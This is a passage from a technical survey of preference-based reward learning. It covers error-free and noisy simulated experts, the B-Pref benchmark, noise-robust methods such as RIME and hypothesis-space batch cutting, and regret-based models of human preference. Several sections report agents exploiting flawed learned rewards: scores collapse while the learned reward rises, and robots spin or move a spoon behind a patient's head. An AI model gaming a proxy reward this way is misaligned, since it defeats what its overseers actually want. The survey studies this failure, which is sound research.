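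Ties make the question harder, especially in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that in a large share of pairs neither clip has any. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are ties of this kind. If a 10% mislabelling rate affects only the other 100, the learner receives 90 correct preferences and 10 wrong ones. If it also turns a tenth of the ties into a preference for one clip or the other, the learner receives another 90 preferences for differences that don't exist. Ibarz and colleagues don't specify which they simulated. A person who misreads a clip could make either kind of error, so the harm found in this game might underestimate or overestimate the harm from human mistakes.

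### Correct answers, bad policies

Some of the most useful results with error-free simulated experts are failures, because they show that correct answers alone are not enough to learn a good reward function.

Ibarz and colleagues took the learned reward from their best simulated run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than the original one, and its game score collapsed while its learned reward kept rising. The learned reward was wrong about behaviour that no answer had covered, and the new agent found that behaviour. Neither of the two causes that remain with a simulated expert quite describes this problem, because the network had fitted the answers and the agent had maximised the learned reward.

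Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this kind of failure systematically. They made conditions as favourable as they could. For each task they collected 324 recordings of a simulated robot, ranging from expert behaviour to random movement, and used the true reward to decide which recording was better in every possible pair. This gave 52,326 correct answers per task, about 75 times as many as the 2017 robot experiments used. The learner's input included everything it needed to work out the true reward. They then tested the learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings and used it to train a robot.

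| Task | Learned reward picks the better recording | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the robot can't explain these results. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45 under the learned reward, while the policy that reaches the target scored 3.4, so the robot had found the behavior that the learned reward favored.

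The feeding task shows that a learned reward can be right about nearly every recording and still teach the robot the wrong behaviour. In almost all of the recordings, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it further towards the back of the head was nearly the same as moving it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured movement towards the back of the head, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

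In the recordings of the reaching task, speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun, moving faster than in any recording. Removing inputs that don't affect the reward, such as joint angles and angular velocities, improved the results drastically. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the reward. The scratching robot kept failing even with more data, larger networks and no irrelevant inputs. It improved only when the researchers added an input that directly indicates whether a scratch has occurred.

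The diagnosis was different in a fifth environment, the running robot HalfCheetah. With the two larger sets of answers, the learned reward scored the good policy about the same as the robot's own policy or higher, but the robot still ran badly. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning and expect that more careful tuning would fix it. They could tell the two kinds of failure apart only because they knew the true reward.

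Correct answers can also be ambiguous. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a task in which a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and during training the larger cube was always red. Every simulated answer was correct, but fitted "prefer the red cube" as well as "prefer the larger cube". The learned reward ranked 98% of new pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the reward usually favoured the wrong cube. A pushing task with the same flaw lost almost no accuracy when the input was a list of measurements. When the simulated expert also gave its reason, "the cube is larger", and the learner trained on two tasks together, accuracy on the swapped cubes rose to 82%. Hwang and colleagues point out that human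 reasons may be noisier than these.

The evidence is mixed on whether collecting more answers during training helps. Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the learned reward only when they froze it. When they kept updating it, new answers corrected each loophole as the agent began to use it. In a similar test, which they call preliminary, Tien and colleagues collected 50 rounds of new comparisons from the robot's latest behaviour, and the failure remained. The two studies used different tasks and learning algorithms, so it's unclear which result is more typical.

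The usual scoring method can miss such failures because it measures only the agent that trained alongside the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) repeated the frozen-reward test on HalfCheetah with 50 new agents for each setting. They varied how long the original agent trained between questions while keeping the number of answers fixed. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. They argue that the original agent soon produced mostly good behaviour, so the answers rarely covered the stages between bad and good behaviour that a new agent has to go through. Their expert made errors, but it chose its answers by the same softmax formula that the learner assumed, so a wrong preference model can't explain the failures either.

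Some learned rewards are less fragile. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same test for rewards that start from a flawed formula and use feedback to correct it. New policies came close to the best possible performance in all three environments. But in the blood glucose control environment, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

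### How far a result with correct answers carries

These failures are the best evidence for testing with an error-free expert. If Tien and colleagues had used human answers, readers could have blamed the spinning robot on the contractors' mistakes. Because the method failed with 52,326 correct answers, it has a problem that more careful contractors would not fix.

But a failure with error-free answers doesn't guarantee a failure with people, because human answers can contain useful information that the ground-truth reward lacks. Ant and Enduro were early examples. More recently, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used simulated answers for all but one of the benchmark tasks in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The exception used a collection of recordings of a one-legged robot. Even large numbers of simulated answers were ineffective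 there with the existing methods they tried, so they switched to human answers. With ten human answers, their own method scored 91, about the same as the 88 from training on the ground-truth reward.

Success with an error-free simulated expert is even less transferable to people. It shows that a method can recover a usable reward from correct comparisons, but not whether it will do so from people's comparisons. The agents of Ibarz and colleagues mastered Pong with very few simulated answers in every setup, yet did clearly worse when people answered. The simulated runs could not have predicted this, because the simulated expert's answers were based on points, while the people wanted to see the ball hit. Even Metcalf and colleagues, who defend the error-free expert, found its answers a good proxy only under some circumstances.

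A test with correct answers also doesn't show how quickly a method breaks down when some are wrong. Tien and colleagues repeated their experiments with several of the fallible experts from B-Pref. The trained robots did much worse, although the learned rewards still ranked new pairs about as accurately as before. In one set of runs with softmax choice, adding more comparisons seemed to make the robot worse, even though fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong. For the feeding task, the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, where zero means the two are equivalent. The reward learned from answers with mistakes was slightly closer to the true one than the reward learned without them on the behaviour in the recordings (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the behaviour that the robot went on to produce (0.164 against 0.130).

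## The case for testing with simulated experts that make mistakes

An algorithm that will eventually learn from people has to handle wrong answers, and a test with only correct answers may favour an algorithm that does worse with people. An algorithm that draws stronger conclusions from each answer can learn from fewer of them when they are correct, but wrong answers also mislead it more.

Cheng and colleagues found this pattern when they compared PEBBLE with Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), a later refinement of PEBBLE that aims to need fewer answers:

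| Task | PEBBLE, no errors | MRN, no errors | PEBBLE, with flips | MRN, with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 877 | 914 | 692 | 537 |
| Quadruped (return) | 620 | 683 | 209 | 140 |
| Press a button (success) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| Hammer in a screw (success) | 37% | 67% | 26% | 6% |

The columns with flips average over five random-mistake rates of up to 30%. Results varied a lot between runs, so a single row is weak evidence. But on all four tasks, MRN did at least as well as PEBBLE when the answers were correct and worse when some were wrong, so a researcher who tested only with correct answers would have picked MRN.

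Cheng and colleagues tested five algorithms on six tasks at five error rates, with ten runs each, for a total of 1,500 runs. A comparison this large is feasible only because a program makes the expert's errors.

### What the B-Pref benchmark found

Lee and colleagues used two locomotion tasks, one with a walker and one with a four-legged robot called Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They kept everything except the simulated expert's answers fairly easy, because a poor score might otherwise have reflected trouble with vision or exploration. The agent received positions and velocities instead of camera images, and the ground-truth reward came at every step instead of only on success.

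PEBBLE was compared with PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. The two differ mainly in how they use old experience. PrefPPO learns only from the current policy's latest experience and then discards it, so it tolerates a changing reward function but needs much more experience. PEBBLE stores everything the agent has done and learns from it repeatedly, so it has to relabel the stored rewards when the reward function changes.

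PEBBLE starts with an exploration phase, in which the bonus for a state is the logarithm of its distance to one of its nearest neighbours among the states already visited. Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same kind of phase and the same rule for choosing pairs, so their comparison mostly reflects differences between the two learners. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most settings, and by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks. Each result is an interquartile mean, which averages the ten runs after leaving out the best and worst quarters.

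Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal experts, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which make random errors. Surprisingly, ties and skipped pairs were sometimes more useful than perfect answers, particularly on Quadruped. When Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE on the same robot, its average return was 620 with the Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. They used only five runs, and the Oracle runs had a standard deviation of 194, so either gap could be luck, although two studies found a difference in the same direction.

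An expert that always names the better segment isn't necessarily the most informative one. Ties might help because they pull the learned returns of nearly equal segments together, which is closer to the truth. If an error-free expert instead prefers a segment whose return is 0.01 higher, the loss keeps falling as the learned gap grows, so training pushes the two apart. Skipping might help by removing distinctions between two failures. Nobody has tested either explanation.

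Lee and colleagues also used Quadruped to compare the usual way of choosing pairs, by disagreement between the reward networks, with some alternatives:

- Random choice served as the baseline.
- Entropy picks the pairs for which a single network's prediction is closest to 50%.
- Coverage picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another.

Choosing questions by disagreement or entropy worked best, even though it led to more ties from the Equal expert. Choosing by coverage was no better than choosing at random and slowed the system down. These results come from one robot, however, and Christiano and colleagues had found that choosing by disagreement hurt on some tasks. Having the expert answer more questions early or late in training brought no big gain on most tasks.

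The benchmark exposed a weakness to flipped answers without fixing it, since label smoothing gained little.

### RIME: filtering out suspect answers

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, adds a filter to PEBBLE. The filter relies on the fact that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a wrong answer tends to have a higher loss than a correct one while the network is still learning.

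The size of the difference follows from a short calculation. Assume that no correct answer has a loss above $\rho$. The network then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for a wrong answer. The loss of a wrong answer is therefore at least

$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, correct answers have a probability of 90% or more and wrong answers have 9.5% or less, so the loss of a wrong answer is at least 2.35. Any answer with a smaller loss must be correct.

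In practice nobody knows $\rho$, because nobody knows which answers are correct. RIME substitutes the highest loss among the answers it used in the previous round and adds a margin:

$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + w\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and the weight $w$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The margin protects correct answers about unfamiliar behaviour, which can also have high losses at first. Each time RIME refits the reward, it sorts all the answers again:

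1. It keeps an answer if the loss is below $\tau$.
2. It reverses an answer if the loss is above 6.9, which means that the network gave it a probability of less than one in a thousand.
3. It leaves out the answers in between.

In the walker experiments with 30% of the expert's answers flipped, $\tau$ settled at 0.97. If the learned reward puts segment A ahead of segment C by 5 points and the expert picks C, the loss is 5.0, which is above $\tau$, so RIME leaves the answer out. If the learned gap were 7 points, RIME would change the answer to A.

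A threshold of 0.97 corresponds to a probability of 38%. On the button task, $\tau$ settled at 0.71, which corresponds to 49%, so by the end of training RIME was keeping almost no answer that contradicted its own network. That works well if the network is roughly right, but otherwise the filter throws out the answers that could correct it.

RIME therefore starts training the reward network during the exploration phase, when PEBBLE leaves it untrained. The network learns to predict the exploration bonus. RIME then carries it into the main phase, together with the network that estimates future reward, which PEBBLE resets. As a result, the agent's goal changes more gradually, and the agent forgets less of what it learned while exploring.

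On the walker, with 1,000 answers and a 30% flip rate, the warm start helped the filter even though the bonus has nothing to do with the task. PEBBLE scored 431 alone, 483 with the warm start, 457 with the filter, and 741 with both. On the button task, most of the gain came from the filter alone, which raised the success rate from 22% to 65%, while the full method reached 80%.

When Cheng and colleagues held the number of answers fixed and raised the flip rate, they got these averages over five runs, with PEBBLE's score first and RIME's second:

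| Task and number of answers | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 877 / 959 | 749 / 909 | 490 / 806 | 230 / 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 620 / 678 | 292 / 484 | 171 / 400 | 125 / 117 |
| Button, 10,000 | 100% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 22% / 92% | 18% / 39% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 37% / 56% | 37% / 47% | 20% / 41% | 16% / 2% |

PEBBLE's losses differ greatly between tasks. Flipping 10% of the answers cut its return by more than half on Quadruped but hardly affected its performance on the hammer task. RIME made the largest difference at a 20% flip rate, but at 30% it was no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and worse on the hammer task. RIME did better with more answers, reaching 301 on Quadruped with 4,000 and 58% on the hammer task with 80,000. In one comparison, Cheng and colleagues set the 301 against a PEBBLE score of 125, but elsewhere 125 is PEBBLE's score with half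 as many answers, and with 4,000 it scored 165. On a sixth task, a running robot called Cheetah, RIME had no advantage over PEBBLE on average.

A much simpler filter achieved much of the gain. It drops a set share of the answers, choosing those with the highest losses. Cheng and colleagues let that share rise to 30% in runs where 30% of the answers were wrong. The filter scored 295 on Quadruped and 74% on the button task, against RIME's 301 and 80%. RIME was clearly ahead on the walker (741 against 572) and had a higher average with the hammer (58% against 38%). The simple filter also benefited from a cut-off that matched the true error rate, which nobody would know for a human expert.

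Filtering has a limit, because at a 50% flip rate the answers contain no information. Cheng and colleagues judged that RIME failed at 45% on the walker and at 40% on Cheetah, and ten times as many answers didn't prevent the failures.

### Discarding candidate rewards by vote

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats every possible setting of the reward network's weights as a candidate reward function, and doesn't try to identify the expert's wrong answers. If the expert never made mistakes, the learner could discard every candidate that disagreed with the expert's preference after each comparison, until only good candidates remained. A single wrong answer would ruin this procedure, because the learner would permanently discard the true reward function, which disagrees with that answer.

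The method therefore collects answers in batches of $N = 10$ and counts how many each candidate agrees with. A candidate survives the batch if

$$\text{number of agreements} \ge \lfloor (1-\gamma)N \rfloor$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest share of wrong answers that the researchers want to allow for. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor, which has the same symbol.) With $\gamma = 0.2$, a candidate needs eight agreements out of ten. As long as no batch contains more than two wrong answers, the true reward always gets its eight and survives. A bad candidate can also slip through a batch, but to survive for long it has to do so every time. The price of this caution is that each batch eliminates fewer candidates, so learning probably takes more answers.

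Counting agreements also limits the harm any one mistake can do. Under the usual softmax loss, a wrong answer about an obvious pair produces the largest correction. In the vote, a wrong answer takes one agreement away from a candidate, whether the pair is obvious or close.

A network has far too many weights for anyone to check every candidate, so Xie and colleagues keep a sample of 16 networks. After each batch they:

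1. adjust the networks to pass the votes on all batches so far, using a smoothed version of the count that training can follow;
2. remove any network that still fails the exact count;
3. fill the gaps with slightly altered copies of the survivors.

The expert sees a pair only if at least five of the 16 networks prefer each trajectory. These experiments use a planner instead of a trained policy. The planner simulates hundreds of short action sequences at a time and uses the average reward from the 16 networks to choose what to do.

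The comparison method uses the same planner but fits three networks with the softmax loss, as PEBBLE does. Its score comes first in each pair, and the last column gives the planner's score with the ground-truth reward:

| Task | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 143 / 138 | 101 / 137 | 52 / 131 | 43 / 111 | 149 |
| Walker | 444 / 459 | 421 / 441 | 402 / 447 | 277 / 417 | 473 |
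| Humanoid stands up | 107 / 135 | 86 / 148 | 84 / 118 | 69 / 107 | 210 |

The walker scores aren't comparable with those in the previous tables, because Xie and colleagues wrote their own reward formula and used shorter episodes. At 30% flips, the voting method kept 81% of its error-free score on the pole task, while the softmax method kept 30%. The voting method also came closer than the softmax method to the true-reward score on two harder tasks in which a robot hand turns an object, and on a third in which a four-legged robot rears up on its hind legs.

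These results depend on favourable conditions, because Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the actual error rate and flipped a random selection of answers within each batch. The Mistake expert in B-Pref flips each answer independently, so the number of errors varies from batch to batch. At a rate of 20%, about a third of batches of ten would contain more than two errors, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The method might still work, since a network close to the true reward could be kept even when the true reward was eliminated.

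An exact value of $\gamma$ seems unnecessary. On the walker with 20% flips, $\gamma = 0.3$ worked about as well as 0.2, while $\gamma = 0$ did much worse. A user would therefore need only a cautious upper estimate of how often people err, though getting one would still require measurement.

Xie and colleagues compared their method only with the softmax baseline, so it's unclear whether their method handles errors better than RIME does. They also describe a third approach, from Heo and colleagues (2025), which trains on blends of several answers so that no single answer counts for too much. Xie and colleagues object that a wrong answer contaminates every blend that includes it.

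### Errors in other kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues carried the idea of programmed errors beyond comparisons. They simulated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections of a given segment
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

Flipping an answer makes no sense for most of these types of feedback, since a rating or a demonstration has no opposite. Metz and colleagues could still add noise to the underlying reward, as they did for comparisons, or to the states and actions in demonstrations.

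On the two robots for which Metz and colleagues show the effect in detail, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the ground-truth reward as noise increased. Those learned from descriptions lost the least, but descriptions are also the hardest feedback to collect, because a person would have to judge a whole cluster of states at once. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent, especially with corrections, although it made the learned reward fit worse. They suspect that the noise acts like label smoothing and reduces the focus on nearly equal pairs.

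Kim and colleagues adapted B-Pref's flaws to approval labels, where a user marks a single segment as good or bad. Their simulated user gives each segment a score $S$ between 0 and 1 and calls it good if the score is above 0.5. Mistakes become flipped labels, and short-sightedness becomes a score that mostly reflects the end of the segment. Ties become labels of one half, given when the score is close to 0.5. Skipping no longer depends on poor behaviour, because the program removes labels at random.

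Choice noise changes the most. The simulated user calls a segment good with probability

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(S - 0.5)}}$$

Since $S$ can't exceed 1, this probability is at most 62% when $\beta = 1$, so even a flawless segment gets a bad label 38% of the time. With B-Pref's walker, the same $\beta$ produced almost no errors on clearly different segments, so $\beta = 1$ is a far harsher test here.

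Kim and colleagues mixed all five flaws by drawing one at random for each label. At the lower of their two noise levels, this altered 16% of the labels, and the formula implies that choice noise accounts for at least nearly half of these. Accidental flips affect only 2% of all labels. Their method groups users with similar tastes and trains one policy per group. At both noise levels, it mostly kept its advantage over training a separate policy for each user. But because the flaws were mixed, the experiment can't show which of them the method withstands.

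A robustness test can also be uninformative when something other than the answers limits performance. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained policies for 12 simulated users with different tastes, using the policy that suited one user as a starting point for another. When they added B-Pref noise to the answers, average user satisfaction fell from 0.51 to 0.39 in one of four environments and rose slightly in the other three. The noise also had little effect in most environments on standard training with each user's learned reward. It apparently mattered less there than the difficulty of optimising the rewards, so a good score is little evidence of how the method would handle worse answers.

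### Do the programmed mistakes resemble human ones?

The simulated experts in B-Pref have flaws that are easy to program, and nobody derived the settings for those flaws from people judging these robots. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the flaws match real human behaviour, but defend them as a way to isolate one effect at a time.

This is a good defence of the benchmark as a diagnostic tool. If PEBBLE's success rate on the button task drops from 93% to 22% when the flip rate doubles, it is vulnerable to random errors, whatever other mistakes people make. But the defence doesn't show that an algorithm that withstands the programmed flaws will also withstand human ones. That requires human errors to resemble the programmed ones in the respects that affect the algorithm.

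Cheng and colleagues argue that a method that performs well with several simulated experts has a better chance with real ones. They developed RIME against random flips because these had hurt performance the most, and they expected a method that handled the hardest case to work on easier ones. RIME did work better than PEBBLE with the short-sighted expert, scoring 952 on the walker against PEBBLE's 763. Cheng and colleagues still list the difference between human errors and B-Pref's as a limitation, and Metz and colleagues likewise call for noise fitted to measurements of people.

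Random flips may be the most damaging flaw in B-Pref, but they are easy to deal with in one respect, because they follow no consistent pattern. Both robust methods depend on correct answers outnumbering wrong ones about similar behaviour. A consistent departure from the written reward breaks this condition, as when contractors marked down every death in Montezuma's Revenge. RIME's network would probably learn their dislike of deaths as a general pattern and then filter out the answers that contradict it. The batch vote would eliminate the ground-truth reward as soon as this dislike caused more wrong answers in a batch than $\gamma$ allows.

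Cheng and colleagues' small test with people also suggests that a flip rate describes human error poorly. Nearly 40% of the five students' answers about backflips disagreed with the expert-written reward, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The clips from the two algorithms were shuffled together, so the students didn't know which one they were teaching. In the simulations, RIME failed on Cheetah when 40% of answers were randomly flipped, even with 10,000 answers. Backflips may simply be easier to learn, but it's also possible that many of the students' disagreements with the reward were consistent judgements that the robot could learn from.

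## The case that people do not judge segments by a noisy sum of rewards

The simulated experts in B-Pref err in different ways, but all of them judge a segment by the rewards inside it. Some researchers think that people judge segments by something else. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because it ends before the crash, while the scrape lowers the second clip's reward. Most people would presumably still prefer the second.

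Adding random errors can't fix this. The error-free expert always picks the doomed car. A lower β or a higher ε brings the answers closer to a coin toss, but as long as ε is below one half, the expert never picks the escaping car more often than the doomed one. If people judge clips by where they lead, the main fault of simulated experts is that they add up rewards, and changing their error rate won't make them answer like people.

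### Judging a segment by its regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare what the agent did with the best it could have done. They call the shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the segment's return and $V^*(s)$, the value of state $s$, is the return that the best possible policy would collect from there until the end of the episode. The first term is what the agent could have earned. The bracket contains what it did earn plus the most it can still earn. A segment without a single bad decision has a regret of zero, and every other segment has a positive regret.

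Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, where the episode ends. It starts five steps from the goal, so the best policy would collect −5. One segment shows the robot taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away:

| Segment | Return | Best return afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
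| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −9 | 4 |

An expert that compares returns is indifferent, because both are −2. Knox and colleagues put regret into the usual softmax formula instead:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)]}}$$

The gap of 4 means that the expert prefers the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

Regret and return rank two segments the same way if both start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, again assuming that actions have predictable results. They differ because experts usually see short clips that end before the consequences of the actions appear. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game, almost every pair of short clips has the same return.

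The earlier walker example shows how regret differs from short-sightedness. Segment A had a return of 21 but ended in a stumble, while B had a steady 20 and C a steady 16. Suppose all three start in the same state, and the stumble leaves the walker so off balance that the best policy would earn 3 points less from there. A regret-based expert then picks B over A 88% of the time. The Myopic expert also picks B over A, but it always prefers C to A too. The regret-based expert prefers A to C 88% of the time, because the 3-point loss from the stumble is smaller than A's 5-point lead in return.

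Regret could also explain the human answers in Enduro. An agent that has nearly passed a car is closer to its next points, so an answer that is wrong when segments are compared by return is correct when they are compared by regret.

When chance plays a part, the formula above would reward good luck. Knox and colleagues therefore judge each action by its average result:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

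Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100. Buying it earns −0.9 on average, so the purchase has a regret of 0.9 whether or not the ticket wins. An expert that compares returns would prefer a clip of the winning ticket to a clip in which the agent keeps its money. An expert that compares regrets would prefer the clip in which the agent keeps its money 71% of the time. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer either way, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

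A regret-based expert is harder to simulate than one that adds up rewards, because the program has to calculate how well the best policy would do from every state. A computer can do this for a small grid. For the walker, a well-trained policy would have to stand in for the best one, and the simulated expert's answers would depend on how good that policy was.

### The delivery game

To compare the two models on real answers, Knox and colleagues taught people a game and its scoring rules, so they could calculate the return and regret of every clip. The player drives a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1, and a roadblock costs an extra $1. The episode ends when the van reaches the destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which loses $50.

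After some practice, each participant judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers recruited 143 people through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They dropped 58 for poor results in a quiz about the rules and 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers.

These answers followed more than the return. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. Knox and colleagues then measured how well each preference model predicted the answers, using the true scoring rules and the cross-entropy loss. They fitted the scale of the reward separately for each model, so neither had an unfair β. The last column converts the loss into the (geometric) average probability that the model gave to the actual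 answers:

| Preference model | Loss | Probability of the actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Return, start value and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than return did, but neither came close to predicting them all. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because people could answer "same", which gives every model a loss of at least 0.69 on that answer. The gap between return and regret might be smaller for ordinary clips, because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree.

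If the weight of the return is 1, regret implies a weight of 1 for the value of the final state and −1 for the value of the first. The fitted weights, in the last row, were 0.94 and −0.53. People seemed to give the value of the van's final position almost as much weight as regret implies, but the value of its starting position only about half as much.

Allowing for a fixed chance of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the predictions here, even when that chance was fitted to the data. This doesn't show that careless errors are rare, because the data excluded 35 of the 85 people who passed the quiz, all of whom had at some point preferred hitting a sheep. The study is good evidence that careful people consider more than the return, but it doesn't show whether this matters more than careless errors when participants aren't screened.

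Knox and colleagues also used the answers to learn reward functions. Regret is hard to calculate during learning because it depends on the best policy, which in turn depends on the reward function being learned. They therefore prepared 70 policies in advance and calculated how many coins, brick cells and so on the van would go on to encounter from every position under each one. Multiplying these totals by any candidate reward function's weights gives the return of each policy, and the highest of the 70 returns approximates the value of the position. The program uses a smooth version of the maximum so that training can use its gradients. This works for a reward function with six components, but the researchers didn't try it with deep neural networks.

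They split the human answers into equal parts, learned a reward function from each part and calculated the best policy for it. They scored policies on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for an optimal one, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. When each part had about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. When each part had between 18 and 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, so its main practical advantage in this game was that it needed fewer answers.

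Another result looks more dramatic, but it is evidence of a weakness in the return model as a tool for learning more than of how people judge segments. With only the first 1,437 answers, the policy learned with the return model scored −12.7, while the one learned with the regret model scored 0.999. The return model failed because comparisons of equally long segments can't determine the zero point of its reward. If the learned reward for an ordinary move comes out positive, the van does best by driving forever and never delivering anything. Knox and colleagues solved the problem by collecting more answers, including some about segments that end early. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the score fell back to −12.7. They also prove this weakness mathematically.

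If people do judge by regret, most existing systems learn with the wrong model. Knox and colleagues simulated this mismatch and its reverse on 100 random maps of the delivery game. Each learner did best when the expert followed the model the learner assumed. Assuming returns when the expert used regret was less harmful than assuming regret when the expert used returns. So the usual learner, which assumes returns, may still get useful rewards from regret-based answers, and the regret learner may be more sensitive to an expert who departs from its assumptions.

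### Does the expert have to know the best move?

The regret model assumes that experts can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, because a person can penalise a bad decision only if they recognise it as one. This is difficult for someone judging a chess opening or an unfamiliar robot. Adding up rewards is easier, because the expert needs to know only what happened in the segment.

Knox and colleagues accept that the assumption will be less accurate where people have less expertise. They reply that learning from demonstrations often rests on a similar assumption, that people can show the agent behaviour at least close to optimal. They also designed the delivery game to test the assumption in difficult conditions. Bad behaviour is easy to spot in the game, but the best route is hard to work out from most positions. Regret still predicted people's answers better than return did.

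This is a good reply to the claim that people need perfect knowledge. A rough sense of whether the van is getting closer to its destination seems to be enough, and the softmax formula allows for mistakes in close cases. But the participants could see the whole map and had practised on it. The reply also doesn't cover an expert who is consistently wrong about how the world works. Such an expert will repeatedly prefer bad decisions, and the learner will take them for good ones.

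### When the expert is wrong about the world

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, try to solve this problem by separating what people want from what they believe. In their model, people score a segment by its bootstrapped return:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

This looks like the bracket in the definition of regret, but $V$ is now whatever the person expects to follow, which may be wrong.

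The robot from above can illustrate a point that Marklund and Van Roy make with a treasure on a grid. Suppose the robot stands in a corridor of eight cells. The goal is at the right end, five steps away, and the left end is a dead end two steps away. The expert wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, so that one more step left from the left end would reach the goal. After two steps to the left, the expert therefore expects to need only one more, for a score of −2 − 1 = −3. After two steps to the right, the score is −2 − 3 = −5. As a result, the expert prefers the steps towards the dead end 88% of the time.

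A learner that assumes regret and is given the real corridor can't attribute this preference to a false belief. It has to assign reward to the left wall, and the trained robot goes there. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions, one for the reward and one, $V$, for the expert's expectations. It can separate them because $V$ counts only when a segment ends in a state, whereas the reward for an action in that state counts whenever the segment continues from there. After enough comparisons, the learner attributes the appeal of the left wall to the expert's expectations rather than to the reward.

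To test this, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the grid wraps around. The two gave different answers, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Participants in the delivery study provided 36 usable answers each on average, so collecting that many comparisons would take more than 400 people. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same cell, because the expectations then cancel out.

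Marklund and Van Roy also worked out which learners would end up with a reward that matches the person's goals if they had unlimited answers:

| The person judges by | Learner assumes return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | yes | not in general | yes |
| Regret | if the person's beliefs are correct | if the person's beliefs are correct | if the person's beliefs are correct |
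| Bootstrapped return | not in general | not in general | yes |

The middle row assumes that the learner has an accurate model of how the world works. The bootstrapped model never does worse than the others in this table, because it reduces to the return model when the expert expects no further reward after the segment. But all three models fail if people with false beliefs judge by regret.

Marklund and Van Roy collected no human answers, so they did not test which of these models people follow. As a sign that people take the future into account, they cite a finding by Christiano and colleagues that learned rewards seem to reflect rewards that come later. That evidence is weak because it came from agents trained by a simulated expert that only added up rewards.

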